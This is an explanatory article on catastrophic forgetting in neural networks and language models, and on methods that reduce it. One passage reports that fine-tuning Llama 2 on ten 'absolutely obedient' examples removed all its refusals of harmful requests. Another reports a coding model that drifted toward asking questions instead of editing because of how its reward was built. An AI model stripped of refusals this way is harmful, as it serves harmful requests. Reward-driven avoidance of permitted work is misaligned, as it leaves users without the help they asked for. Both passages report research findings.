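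Masip and colleagues also measured how much of the old task a new readout could recover from the changed layer. When the tasks used shared features in identical roles, the new readout removed almost all of the 0.21 loss. The features were intact but had grown longer, and the old readout decoded them incorrectly. When the roles were opposed, a loss of 0.16 remained even though the features' capacity had risen. Masip and colleagues attribute this to the network repacking its features. A readout can rely on interference between two features cancelling out, and a new arrangement can destroy that cancellation without shrinking either feature. Capacity alone therefore doesn't determine what a new readout can recover.

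Adding layers before the readout made forgetting worse. Shared but irrelevant features lost nearly all their capacity. Even tasks with separate features were forgotten to some extent, apparently because the features grew and the old readouts no longer fitted them. Masip and colleagues conjectured that a feature keeps its direction only if all the layers stay coordinated, while any one layer can weaken it. For example, if each of five layers passes on 90% of a feature's strength, only 59% reaches the end. Their deeper models had no non-linear steps between layers, so the result isolates the effect of depth but may not fully apply to ordinary networks.

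### A test on images

The features of a real network are not known in advance, so Masip and colleagues had to estimate them. They trained a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a series of patches, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network learned five tasks of two classes each, starting with dogs and trucks, then cats and cars, and had a separate final readout for each task. To follow features from one task to the next, they used a crosscoder, a second network that represents the activity of several versions of a model using one shared set of features.

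One study examined the five most important features for each task in the network's last layer. As accuracy on the old tasks fell, the overlap between features stayed largely stable, but the feature vectors became shorter and the old readouts detected them more weakly. This suggests that the features faded or became misaligned with the readouts.

To test whether fading or misalignment was the main cause of forgetting, Masip and colleagues rebuilt the readout for each old task, using the new positions of its features and their original importance. If misalignment had been the only cause, this should have restored the old accuracy. It did so only for the first task, which shared features with the second, and made little difference to the others. They concluded that fading was the main cause.

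That conclusion is plausible but rests on an indirect test. The rebuilt readout depends on the crosscoder having found the right features, so it could also have failed because those features were poor. Training a new readout directly on images from the old tasks would better test what the layer still contained. The study was also small, with one type of network, one set of images and four training runs, and Masip and colleagues called the results preliminary. When they repeated the experiment with a single readout covering all ten classes, features faded less and overlapped more, so the main cause of forgetting seems to depend on how the tasks are set up.

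Many features important for the first task seemed to respond to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass. These backgrounds also appear in pictures of other animals and vehicles, so the features stayed active in later tasks, but their usefulness changed. This is close to the worst case in the simplified model.

### Where in the network the loss occurs

Masip and colleagues also looked at two earlier layers of the vision transformer, where features became stronger and gained capacity as the network learned new tasks. This was unexpected, because Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) had found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* that layers near the input remained stable while higher ones changed a great deal. They had trained three types of image network on CIFAR-10, split into two tasks of five classes, and compared each layer's activity before and after the second task.

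Two further tests by Ramasesh and colleagues supported this. Freezing the lowest layers during the second task barely affected how well the network learned it, so those layers had little need to change. Resetting the highest layers to their earlier weights after the second task restored much of the accuracy on the first task, but resetting the lowest layers did not.

The two sets of findings may contradict each other less than they appear to. Ramasesh and colleagues used a similarity measure that compares the overall geometry of a layer's activity. In Masip and colleagues' simplified model, this measure stayed high even when features grew strong enough to spoil the old readouts. Early layers might therefore keep their geometry while some of their features become stronger. The studies also used different kinds of network and different numbers of tasks, and nobody has yet shown which of these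 differences matters.

Ramasesh and colleagues also found that forgetting was worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, which fits their other results. Very similar tasks use the same features to produce the same answers, and very different tasks use different features. Forgetting is greatest when tasks share features but use them to produce different answers.

### Language models that recover

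The clearest evidence that a model can retain knowledge it appears to have lost comes from language models. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) started with a version of Meta's Llama 2 that refused every harmful request in a standard test. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ten examples that gave it a new, absolutely obedient identity, after which it refused none of the requests. They then fine-tuned it on ten other harmful requests paired with refusals, and its refusal rate on the test rose to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model from scratch which requests to refuse.

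For a more controlled test, Zheng and colleagues trained a new language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six facts such as a date of birth and an employer. They then trained it to answer questions about those people (Task 0), followed by questions about 20,000 new people (Task 1). Within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps on Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%.

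To see whether the facts were still there, the researchers briefly retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the Task 0 data and tested them on the other half. Unlike in the savings method, the retraining could not have supplied the answers being tested, because an invented person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. Accuracy on the other half nevertheless returned to nearly 100% in copies taken during the first 150 steps, and to 96% in a copy taken at the end of Task 1.

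Zheng and colleagues called this spurious forgetting. They proposed that the model had kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular kind of question. Changes in the weights partly supported this. The first 150 steps of training on Task 1 changed the weights within nearly the same set of directions used to learn Task 0, as if undoing that learning, while later steps changed them in quite different directions.

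They also traced the problem to the bottom layers, near the input. Keeping those layers fixed during Task 1 raised the final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 44%. Ramasesh and colleagues had traced forgetting to the layers near the output, but they studied image classifiers with a separate readout for each task. Where forgetting starts probably depends on the kind of network and on what the tasks have in common.

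### A shift that hides old facts

The term "task alignment" describes what the model has lost, but doesn't explain how the loss happens. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) proposed a mechanism in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, each with answers drawn from a different group of possible answers. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's group.

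Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered as training continued, before declining slowly. No fact from A reappeared in training, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse. When the new answers came from both groups, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily, with no collapse or recovery.

Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a much simpler model. Each fact has a key, which represents the question, and a value, which is the answer. Every key has a part in common with all the others and a part of its own:

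key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × individual part

Both parts have length 1, and the individual parts of different keys are nearly orthogonal, so the dot product of any two keys is close to α. As in the calculation for French's thesis, a correction for one fact affects another in proportion to the dot product of their keys. All the new answers lie in B's group, so at first the corrections point in much the same direction. Their effects through the shared part therefore add up, while those through the individual parts largely cancel.

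As a result, the internal representations of all the old facts shift together towards B's group of answers, while the relations among them barely change. Even at the lowest point, the simple model still ranked the right answer first among A's answers for most of the facts in A, but it now scored the answers in B's group even higher.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales a layer's activity to a fixed length. Suppose the individual part of a representation has length 1 and the shared shift, at right angles to it, has length 3. Rescaling the whole representation to length 1 shrinks the individual part to 1/√10, or about 0.32. Early in training, this shrinking helps the model with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once those parts point to the right answers, shrinking them is harmful, so training removes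 the shift and the old facts become readable again. In the simple model without normalisation, the old facts never recovered.

Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact build up and cause the slow decline, which Palit and colleagues regard as the truly catastrophic part of forgetting. When they subtracted the average change in the transformer's output scores for A's facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. This is strong evidence for the mechanism because the subtraction removes only the proposed cause.

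### Facts that stay hidden

The transformer's training data had been designed to produce this effect, so Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on new facts while tracking its recall of facts it had learned earlier. When the new facts concerned invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and then declined, as before, but it never recovered when the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers.

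Palit and colleagues attributed the difference to how predictable the answers were. The type of product gives a clue to the type of manufacturer, as a car model suggests a carmaker. The shared shift therefore keeps helping the model with the new facts, and training creates no pressure to remove it. If this is right, the regularities that help a model generalise to new facts can also keep it from retrieving old ones.

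Most of the old facts were still in the network. For each weight matrix, the researchers found the single direction that accounted for most of the change during fine-tuning, and removed that part of the change. This restored most of the lost facts after fine-tuning on either kind of new data, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new material, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones, so the edit did more than undo part of the training.

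Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts differed in more ways than predictability. So their explanation of why the product facts prevented recovery is less well supported than their finding that most of the old facts survived.

### What "the model forgot X" can mean

A failed test shows only that the model did not produce the expected answer when asked in a particular way. Palit and colleagues cite research in which a different prompt was enough to restore abilities that language models seemed to have lost. In their own product experiment, recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact, so waiting is not a reliable test either.

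It is also easy to overestimate how much old knowledge has survived. A new readout that separates cats from cars may be using general image features that the network would have had without training on cats and cars, so the result should be compared with that of a network that never learned the old task. Resetting layers to their earlier weights puts old knowledge back. Ramasesh and colleagues' resets therefore show that the untouched lower layers could still support the first task, but not that the higher layers had retained anything. Zheng and colleagues' biography test is more convincing because the network must produce arbitrary facts that the retraining did not contain.

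It is harder to show that a network has lost knowledge than to show that the knowledge survives. Complete loss would mean that no readout, prompt or short period of retraining could recover it, and researchers can try only some of these. Loss can also be partial. A faded feature may be readable in principle but too weak to be reliable, and the network may recall an old fact less accurately than before.

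Someone using a deployed model can't get at a hidden fact until a developer retrains the model or finds a prompt that works, so for that user the fact might as well be destroyed. The distinction matters more to a developer who wants to remove dangerous or private information from a model. A failed recall test is weak evidence that the information is gone, because a small amount of further training might restore it, just as such training restored Llama 2's refusals.

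## How can forgetting be reduced, and at what cost?

Interleaved training prevents catastrophic forgetting, but it requires retraining on all the old examples whenever the network learns something new, which is slow and sometimes impossible. Researchers have looked for less demanding methods that give similar protection. All of these methods have drawbacks, usually that they need extra memory or computing time, or reduce the network's ability to learn.

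### Rehearsal

Rehearsal, also called replay, mixes stored old examples into the new training. The error score then includes those examples, so backpropagation corrects new errors on them as they arise. If every old example is available, this is interleaved training, which eliminates forgetting, as French noted in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks* (1997). If only a sample is stored, the protection depends on how well it represents the rest.

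In *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, Liu and Chang (2026) note that in image classification, methods that store old examples typically outperform methods that don't. They say the main drawbacks are that the stored examples take up memory and may contain private information, and that a small sample may be biased.

French objected to rehearsal as a model of human memory because people can remember things without seeing them again. He could still clearly picture his grandfather's kitchen table, which he had not seen for twenty years, although he had seen thousands of other tables since. He suggested that long-term memory internally generates an approximation of the old example.

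### Pseudopatterns

In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed a way to rehearse without the old examples. It replaces them with pseudopatterns, which come from the trained network itself:

1. Before the new training starts, feed the network a random input, such as a random string of 0s and 1s.
2. Record the network's output.
3. Store the input and output together as a pseudopattern, and repeat until there are enough of them.
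4. Mix the pseudopatterns with the new examples and train on the mixture, treating the recorded outputs as correct answers.

This works because the trained network is a function from inputs to outputs, and the pseudopatterns are samples of that function. They don't need to resemble the old examples. One of French's networks had 57 binary input units, which allow more than 10¹⁷ different inputs, so a random input would almost never match a real one.

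The single linear output used earlier to illustrate French's thesis shows how pseudopatterns can prevent new learning. It has four weights. Each pseudopattern adds one equation in those weights by requiring the output for a random hidden pattern to stay the same, even though that pattern may never occur. Four independent pseudopatterns therefore fix all the weights, and the network can't learn anything new. Two stored real examples would give only two equations, so the network could still learn more.

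The limit is less exact in larger, non-linear networks, but French reported a similar problem. With too many pseudopatterns, training could take an extremely long time or never reach a solution.

### Fast and slow memories

James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly argued in 1995 that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by using two memory systems, a theory known as complementary learning systems. To discover the structure that many experiences share, a network must learn gradually from a mixture of examples. But an animal also needs to remember a single event immediately, and forcing one new item into a network that learns gradually can damage what it has already learned. They therefore suggested that the hippocampus learns new events quickly, and that the neocortex, which holds the general structure, then learns them slowly from the hippocampus.

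French thought this was basically right but incomplete, because slow learning alone doesn't protect old knowledge. He trained a small network to copy 12 patterns and then taught it two new associations, at learning rates as low as 0.0001. Over 50 runs, it recognised no more than 1% of the old patterns afterwards, and relearning them took as long as learning them the first time. French had chosen the new associations to be extremely disruptive, so the experiment shows only that slow learning can fail. The result matches the earlier calculation, in which many small steps did the same damage as one large one.

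McClelland and colleagues had shown that new material needs to be interleaved with old. French pointed out that they had not explained where the old material would come from once the original examples were gone. To supply it, he proposed a "pseudo-recurrent" network whose two parts exchange pseudopatterns.

The early-processing part learns new items, and the final-storage part holds what the network has learned so far. When a new item arrives, final storage generates pseudopatterns from random inputs. Early processing trains on the new item and the pseudopatterns together until it has learned them all. In the basic version, French then copied the early-processing weights into final storage. Copying loses no information, but it requires both parts to be the same size, and French considered it psychologically implausible. In another version, early processing generates its own pseudopatterns,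 and final storage trains on those.

French tested this two-way exchange on a database of mushrooms. Final storage first learned to classify 20 mushrooms, 17 of them edible and three poisonous. The network then learned 20 new mushrooms, each paired with an original that had the opposite classification but differed in at most three of 22 attributes, such as cap colour. The two parts passed 40 pseudopatterns in each direction. Averaged over 30 runs, the two-part network still recognised 78% of the original mushrooms, compared with 49% for a standard network, and needed 43 passes rather than 88 to relearn them all.

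French also had networks learn the voting records and party affiliations of 20 members of the US Congress, one member at a time. At the end, a standard network gave exact answers for about 40% of the members. Adding five pseudopatterns to each new item raised this to 65%, and adding 50 raised it to 85%. Errors grew gradually larger the earlier a member had been learned, much as in human forgetting.

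The exchange also changed the network's representations as a side effect. When French trained the basic version on measurements of cats, its activity for "cat" became concentrated in fewer of the 30 hidden units as the number of pseudopatterns increased. This happened without the extra training step that activation sharpening had used to produce similar representations. Networks with more pseudopatterns also remembered the cats better after learning about dogs.

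French expected this compression to make new distinctions between categories harder to learn and the representations more vulnerable to physical damage. He speculated that something similar might explain why people's categories become less flexible with age, but the simulations did not test this. The two-part design also did not solve catastrophic remembering, so a network could still come to treat every input as familiar.

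### Protecting important weights

Another approach restricts how far training can move the weights that matter most to old tasks. In 2002 French and Nick Chater used random inputs to estimate how the error on old material would rise as the weights changed. This was slow and worked only for small models. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) made the idea practical for larger networks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added a penalty to the error on the new task:

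L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the error on the new task, B. Weight i has the value θᵢ, and its value at the end of the old task was θ*ᵢ. Fᵢ is its importance to the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, which is stiffer for more important weights.

To calculate Fᵢ, EWC measures how much a small change in weight i affects the log-probability the network gives to an answer. It squares this sensitivity and averages it over the old examples. The resulting values are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the data constrain the weights. EWC leaves out the rest of the matrix, so it ignores interactions between weights.

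Suppose a new task needs the sum of two weights to rise by 1, and its error is half the square of any shortfall. The weights' importances to the old task are 1 and 0.125, and the penalty strength λ is 1. The table compares EWC with no penalty and with a penalty that resists changes to both weights equally. The last column gives EWC's estimate of the damage to the old task, calculated as half the sum, over both weights, of importance times squared change.

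| Penalty | Change in weight 1 | Change in weight 2 | Rise in the sum | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Equal springs (stiffness 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| EWC | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

EWC learns more of the new task than a penalty that pulls both weights back equally strongly, and it does half as much damage to the old task, because most of the change is in the less important weight. But it still falls short of the new task's target. If both weights had been very important to the old task, EWC would have protected that task by learning little of the new one.

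Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern with images of handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Holding every weight equally strongly to its old value prevented the network from learning new tasks properly. With EWC, it learned a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. The network used much the same weights throughout for tasks with similar shuffles. For tasks with very different shuffles, it used more separate weights near the input but still shared weights near the output.

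In a harder test, a single network learned ten Atari games, with repeated returns to each game. The researchers capped the score for each game at 1, roughly human level, so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 with ordinary training. With EWC, the network learned to play several games but did not match ten separate networks. Besides EWC, the system had two other protections against forgetting: it kept recent experiences of each game for replay, and it had a few parameters specific to each game.

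### Where the importance scores go wrong

Because EWC fell short on Atari, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested its importance scores by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned one game. Noise concentrated in the less important weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the scores contained useful information. But noise confined to changes that should have had no effect, according to the scores, did as much harm as noise concentrated in the less important weights. They concluded that EWC rated some weights as unimportant when they did matter.

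Kirkpatrick and colleagues described adding a separate penalty for each old task. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, pointed out that from the third task onward this counts the first task's data twice and favours earlier tasks, because the weights after the second task already reflect a penalty for moving away from the first task's weights. Huszár's correction uses a single penalty centred on the latest weights and adds up each weight's importance across all the old tasks, so storage no longer grows with the number of tasks.

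EWC has a more basic fault with examples that the network has learned well. It measures a weight's importance by the squared slope of the error, which is tiny near a minimum even if the error rises steeply around it. If a classifier gives the correct answer a probability p, the importance of a weight leading to that answer contains the factor (1 − p)², which is 0.01 when p is 0.9 but only 0.0001 when p is 0.99. Liu and Chang showed that EWC can therefore give very low importance to weights that are crucial to a confident, correct answer.

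Calculating weight importance after training has converged can make the EWC penalty too small to prevent forgetting. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) reports that a penalty calculated this way was only about one ten-thousandth of the ordinary error and had no effect, so the researchers calculated importance earlier in training instead.

Liu and Chang's repair reverses the signs of the network's output scores while calculating importance, so confident answers produce large values. It significantly outperformed the original EWC in their tests. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, extended the diagnosis beyond classification. The commonly used version of EWC is meant to keep the error on each old example constant, so it gives little protection to examples whose error barely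 responds to small changes in the output. Wiest removed this effect by scaling each example's contribution. On ImageNet-R, an image-recognition test, this raised accuracy over EWC by a modest 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07).

### Replay in large language models

The older remedies are harder to use on large language models. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the main reasons: the old data may be unavailable, penalties on the weights add storage and computation, and methods that add new components often need different ones for each task. EWC, for example, stores the old value and the importance of every weight, which adds 14 billion numbers for a model with seven billion weights.

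Calculating importance exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the amount needed grows with the number of possible outputs, as *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) points out. A language model chooses among thousands of possible words or word parts at each step. Many versions of EWC avoid this computation by using only the correct answer for each example, but this leads to the problem with confident answers that Liu and Chang describe.

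Developers can reduce forgetting by replaying some of the pretraining data, the text from which a language model first learns. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, describe replay as popular and effective but inefficient, since the amount of data to replay grows as the model learns more. Because modern models go through several rounds of training, replaying only pretraining text might preserve general knowledge but not the ability to follow instructions, which the model learned later from different data.

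A recent method called re-invocation resembles Robins's pseudopatterns in that the old network supplies the training targets. After fine-tuning, the model answers general-purpose prompts, and further training moves its output probabilities towards those of the original model. Unlike pseudopatterns, the prompts are meaningful rather than random, and the model trains on them after the new learning rather than during it. In experiments reported in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), re-invocation recovered only part of what a model had lost.

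### Low-rank and sparse updates

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of values that fine-tuning can change. It leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A. For an input x, the layer then computes

Wx + B(Ax)

If W is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 32, B and A together contain 131,072 values, or about 3% as many. Training fewer values takes less memory, but the added term still affects every old input for which B(Ax) isn't zero, so a small number of trained values can cause a lot of interference. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that found LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning but also learns less.

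Lin and colleagues instead limited which parts of the network each new fact could change. They replaced one of the model's standard layers with a memory of one million slots. Each slot has a key, which the model uses to find it, and a value, which contributes to the layer's output. The model reads only a small number of slots for each word or word part.

Training every slot that a new fact used still caused catastrophic forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score adapted from document search:

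share of the current reads × log[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

N is the number of batches of ordinary pretraining text used for comparison, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot used in all 1,000 gets a score of zero, since log(1,001/1,001) = 0. For a slot used in only nine, the log is about 4.6. Fine-tuning changes the values of the highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else fixed. This fits French's account of forgetting, in which sparse activity helps only if old and new items use different units.

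In one experiment, researchers taught models based on a 1.3-billion-weight design 1,000 facts in sequence, then tested them on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions. Scores fell by 89% after full fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA, but by only 11% with sparse updates, which learned the new facts equally well. The best sparse results came from using a different optimiser from the other methods. Sparse updates still caused less forgetting when all the methods used the same optimiser, so the choice of optimiser explains only part of the difference.

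Lin and colleagues' model had a memory layer from the start of pretraining, but most existing models were pretrained without one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) describes adding memory layers to already pretrained models. Forgetting was again small, whereas full fine-tuning severely damaged performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

*Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer trade-off in a model with half a billion weights. Sparse updates raised the model's score on a medical exam by 2.5 percentage points and kept two measures of its earlier abilities within about one point of their original values. LoRA and full fine-tuning raised the exam score more but clearly changed both measures. So sparse updates seem to protect old abilities fairly reliably, but they don't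 always match other methods at learning new ones.

### Self-distillation

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce an expert's answers word for word. Those answers may differ greatly from what the model would have written, even when it could have answered correctly in its own way. Shenfeld and colleagues introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which instead trains the model on its own version of the expert's answer.

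The method uses two copies of the model, called the student and the teacher. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher receives the question and an expert's demonstration. At each point in the student's answer, the teacher assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) describes the target as the model's "self-rewrite" of the demonstration.

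This probably reduces forgetting because the student has less to change. On a tool-use task, Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far output probabilities had moved from the original model's. The distance was 1.26 for an ordinarily fine-tuned model and 0.68 for the teacher, which still solved every example. In the earlier formula for interference, a smaller output error also means less disruption to old answers.

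Shenfeld and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, an open model, on chemistry questions. They then tested it on six measures of skills it had before this training, including general knowledge, programming and following instructions. The table gives the scores.

| Method | Chemistry | Average of earlier skills | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 | 65.5 | 74.3 |
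| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 35.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then re-invocation | 66.0 | 60.2 | 52.9 |
| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 66.8 |

SDFT learned the most and lost only one point on average. But instruction following fell by 7.5 points, which a gain of about three points in programming partly offset in the average. A model trained with SDFT on three skills in sequence kept each skill while learning the next, whereas ordinary fine-tuning caused the model to lose earlier skills.

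The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and takes roughly four times as long, because the student generates answers during training. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from a demonstration in its prompt. On the chemistry task, SDFT did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a three-billion-weight model, but beat it by four points with a seven-billion-weight model and by seven points with a 14-billion-weight model. It did not work well for changing a model's general way of answering, such as training a model to write out its reasoning when it did not already do so. The student also sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text...", which made sense only for the teacher.

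### Parts that learn at different speeds

The teacher in SDFT also changes during training, but more slowly than the student. Each step moves its weights between 1% and 5% of the way towards the student's. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a fixed teacher gave worse results because it didn't benefit from what the student had learned. Using the student as the teacher made training unstable, since small random changes could reinforce themselves.

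In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut combined two speeds of learning in a single network. They gave each connection a fast weight, which changed easily and soon decayed, and a slow weight, which was harder to change and lasted longer. In 1999 Robert French questioned whether this could protect old knowledge while the network learned a long sequence of new items, rather than only one or two.

The slow part does a different job in each design. In French's two-part network, final storage supplies approximations of old knowledge. In SDFT, the slow teacher mainly presents new material in a stable form, close to what the model already produces. Sparse memory updates take the difference in speed to an extreme, because a few slots learn while the rest of the network doesn't change.

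### What the methods preserve

Rehearsal and pseudopatterns give the network old outputs to reproduce, and SDFT keeps new outputs close to what the model would already have written. EWC discourages important weights from moving far from their old values. None of these methods directly requires the network to reach its answers in the same way as before. Kirkpatrick and colleagues pointed out that many settings of the weights can give the same performance.

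Suppose a classifier identifies cows by adding up two clues, the animal's shape and a grassy background, each multiplied by a weight. In all the old pictures, either both clues are present or neither is. The weights (1, 0) use only the shape and the weights (0, 1) use only the background, but both give the same answer for every old picture. Rehearsing those pictures would therefore not stop the classifier from switching from one set of weights to the other.

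Pseudopatterns might prevent this switch, because a random input can contain one clue without the other. But in a network with hidden layers, different internal computations can produce the same output for every possible input. EWC would resist the switch if it gave both weights enough importance. But its penalties on changing the weights still let them move somewhat, and can be very weak when the network is confident.

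Sparse memory updates come closest to guaranteeing that the model processes old inputs as it did before. The computation is exactly the same for any old input that uses none of the changed memory slots. If an input does use a changed slot, the model may reach the same answer through a different computation, and Lin and colleagues tested only whether the answers were still correct.

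## Do large language models still forget when they are updated?

Large language models still forget when developers train them further, and how much depends heavily on the method and the data. Users rarely see this happen because developers usually train and test a new version before releasing it.

### How deployed models change

A deployed model's weights normally stay the same. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, as of November 2026, each model ID refers to one set of weights, and any updated version will have a new ID. Some older Claude models have shorter aliases that point to the latest snapshot, so a developer who uses an alias can receive new weights without asking for them. Anthropic also warns that the software around a model can change, including the safety classifiers and the procedure for choosing words from the model's probabilities. A small change in behaviour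 therefore doesn't prove that the model has been retrained.

Chatbots generally store what they remember about users outside the network's weights. Claude keeps information from past chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026). When ChatGPT users switch off references to past chats, OpenAI schedules the information remembered from those chats for deletion within 30 days. Removing one fact from a network's weights is much harder, because the same weights also hold everything else the network has learned.

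At least one product does learn from its users by changing its weights. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result for regressions before releasing it. Cursor had earlier used the same technique on its Tab model.

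Jackson and colleagues give no figures for forgetting, but they describe an unwanted change in behaviour. Composer lost reward when it made a bad edit but not when it made no edit, so training pushed it towards asking users questions instead of making risky edits. The rate of editing fell until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

Retraining this often still seemed rare in late 2026. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026, criticises AI companies for throwing away their most valuable data. It also says they may not need to retrain on that data, because a model could learn a job without any change to its weights if it could take in six months of work as part of its prompt.

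### What ordinary fine-tuning costs

Researchers still find that open models forget a lot when fine-tuned. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports very significant forgetting after standard LoRA fine-tuning of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Replaying an approximation of the old data, together with a mild penalty on changes to the output probabilities, reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the models learned the new task just as well. A stronger penalty almost eliminated forgetting, but the models learned the new task slightly less well.

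*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also reports that replay works, but casts doubt on the belief that LoRA protects old knowledge. In its test on ordinary text, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Forgetting also depended on the model's capacity, the size of the dataset, and the learning rates in both pretraining and fine-tuning, which may be why studies of LoRA disagree.

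Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training as well as its knowledge and skills, even when the new data are unrelated to safety.

### Whether size protects a model

Before 2025, most of the evidence, including the 2022 study by Ramasesh and colleagues, suggested that larger size and more pretraining reduce forgetting. More recent findings are mixed, and Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models might forget more.

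Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, trained several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on 40 million tokens of Korean text. They measured forgetting as the rise, in nats, in the models' error on English text and code. A rise of 0.69 nats means the probability a model gives to the correct next token has halved on average. The larger models forgot less: the rise was 0.66 nats with 410 million weights, 0.47 with 1.4 billion and 0.10 with 12 billion.

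But the larger models had received far less new text relative to their size. When Han and colleagues trained for longer, forgetting kept growing. Between 40 and 160 million tokens, it rose from 0.24 to 0.31 nats in a model with 6.9 billion weights and from 0.04 to 0.08 nats in one with 12 billion. They concluded that large models' forgetting is "deferred rather than absent".

That is a fair description of the trend, but size may still give some protection against forgetting. After 160 million tokens, the 6.9-billion-weight model had been trained on almost as much new text per weight as the 1.4-billion-weight model had after 40 million, and it had still forgotten less. The two models also had different learning rates, so this comparison can't show whether size made the difference.

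There is very little usable evidence on the largest commercial models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports heavy losses in 20 leading models, ten of them closed. But it doesn't explain how anyone fine-tuned the closed models, whose weights are not public, and it describes testing them through frozen snapshots. A frozen snapshot can't show the effects of fine-tuning, so the figures for those models are not reliable.

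### Reinforcement learning forgets less

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on answers it writes itself, whereas supervised fine-tuning uses answers from elsewhere. A scoring rule in RL rewards the good answers, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Training is "on-policy" when the answers come from the current version of the model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL with supervised fine-tuning on a three-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5. They trained dozens of copies with different settings on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested them on six benchmarks of unrelated skills. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on the old skills hardly changed with RL but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss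 of old skills. A robot-control model learning to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found much the same in four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights. They trained the models on following instructions, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, and their tests of old abilities included two sets of safety questions. RL improved the new skills without noticeable losses elsewhere. With a lower learning rate, supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting but couldn't match RL on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

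RL differs from supervised fine-tuning in several ways, and both groups tried to find out which one matters. RL usually makes wrong answers less likely as well as right ones more likely, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether learning from wrong answers explained its advantage. A version of RL that learned only from correct answers retained old skills about as well as the full method. A supervised method that also learned from another model's wrong answers forgot about as much as ordinary fine-tuning. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own answers.

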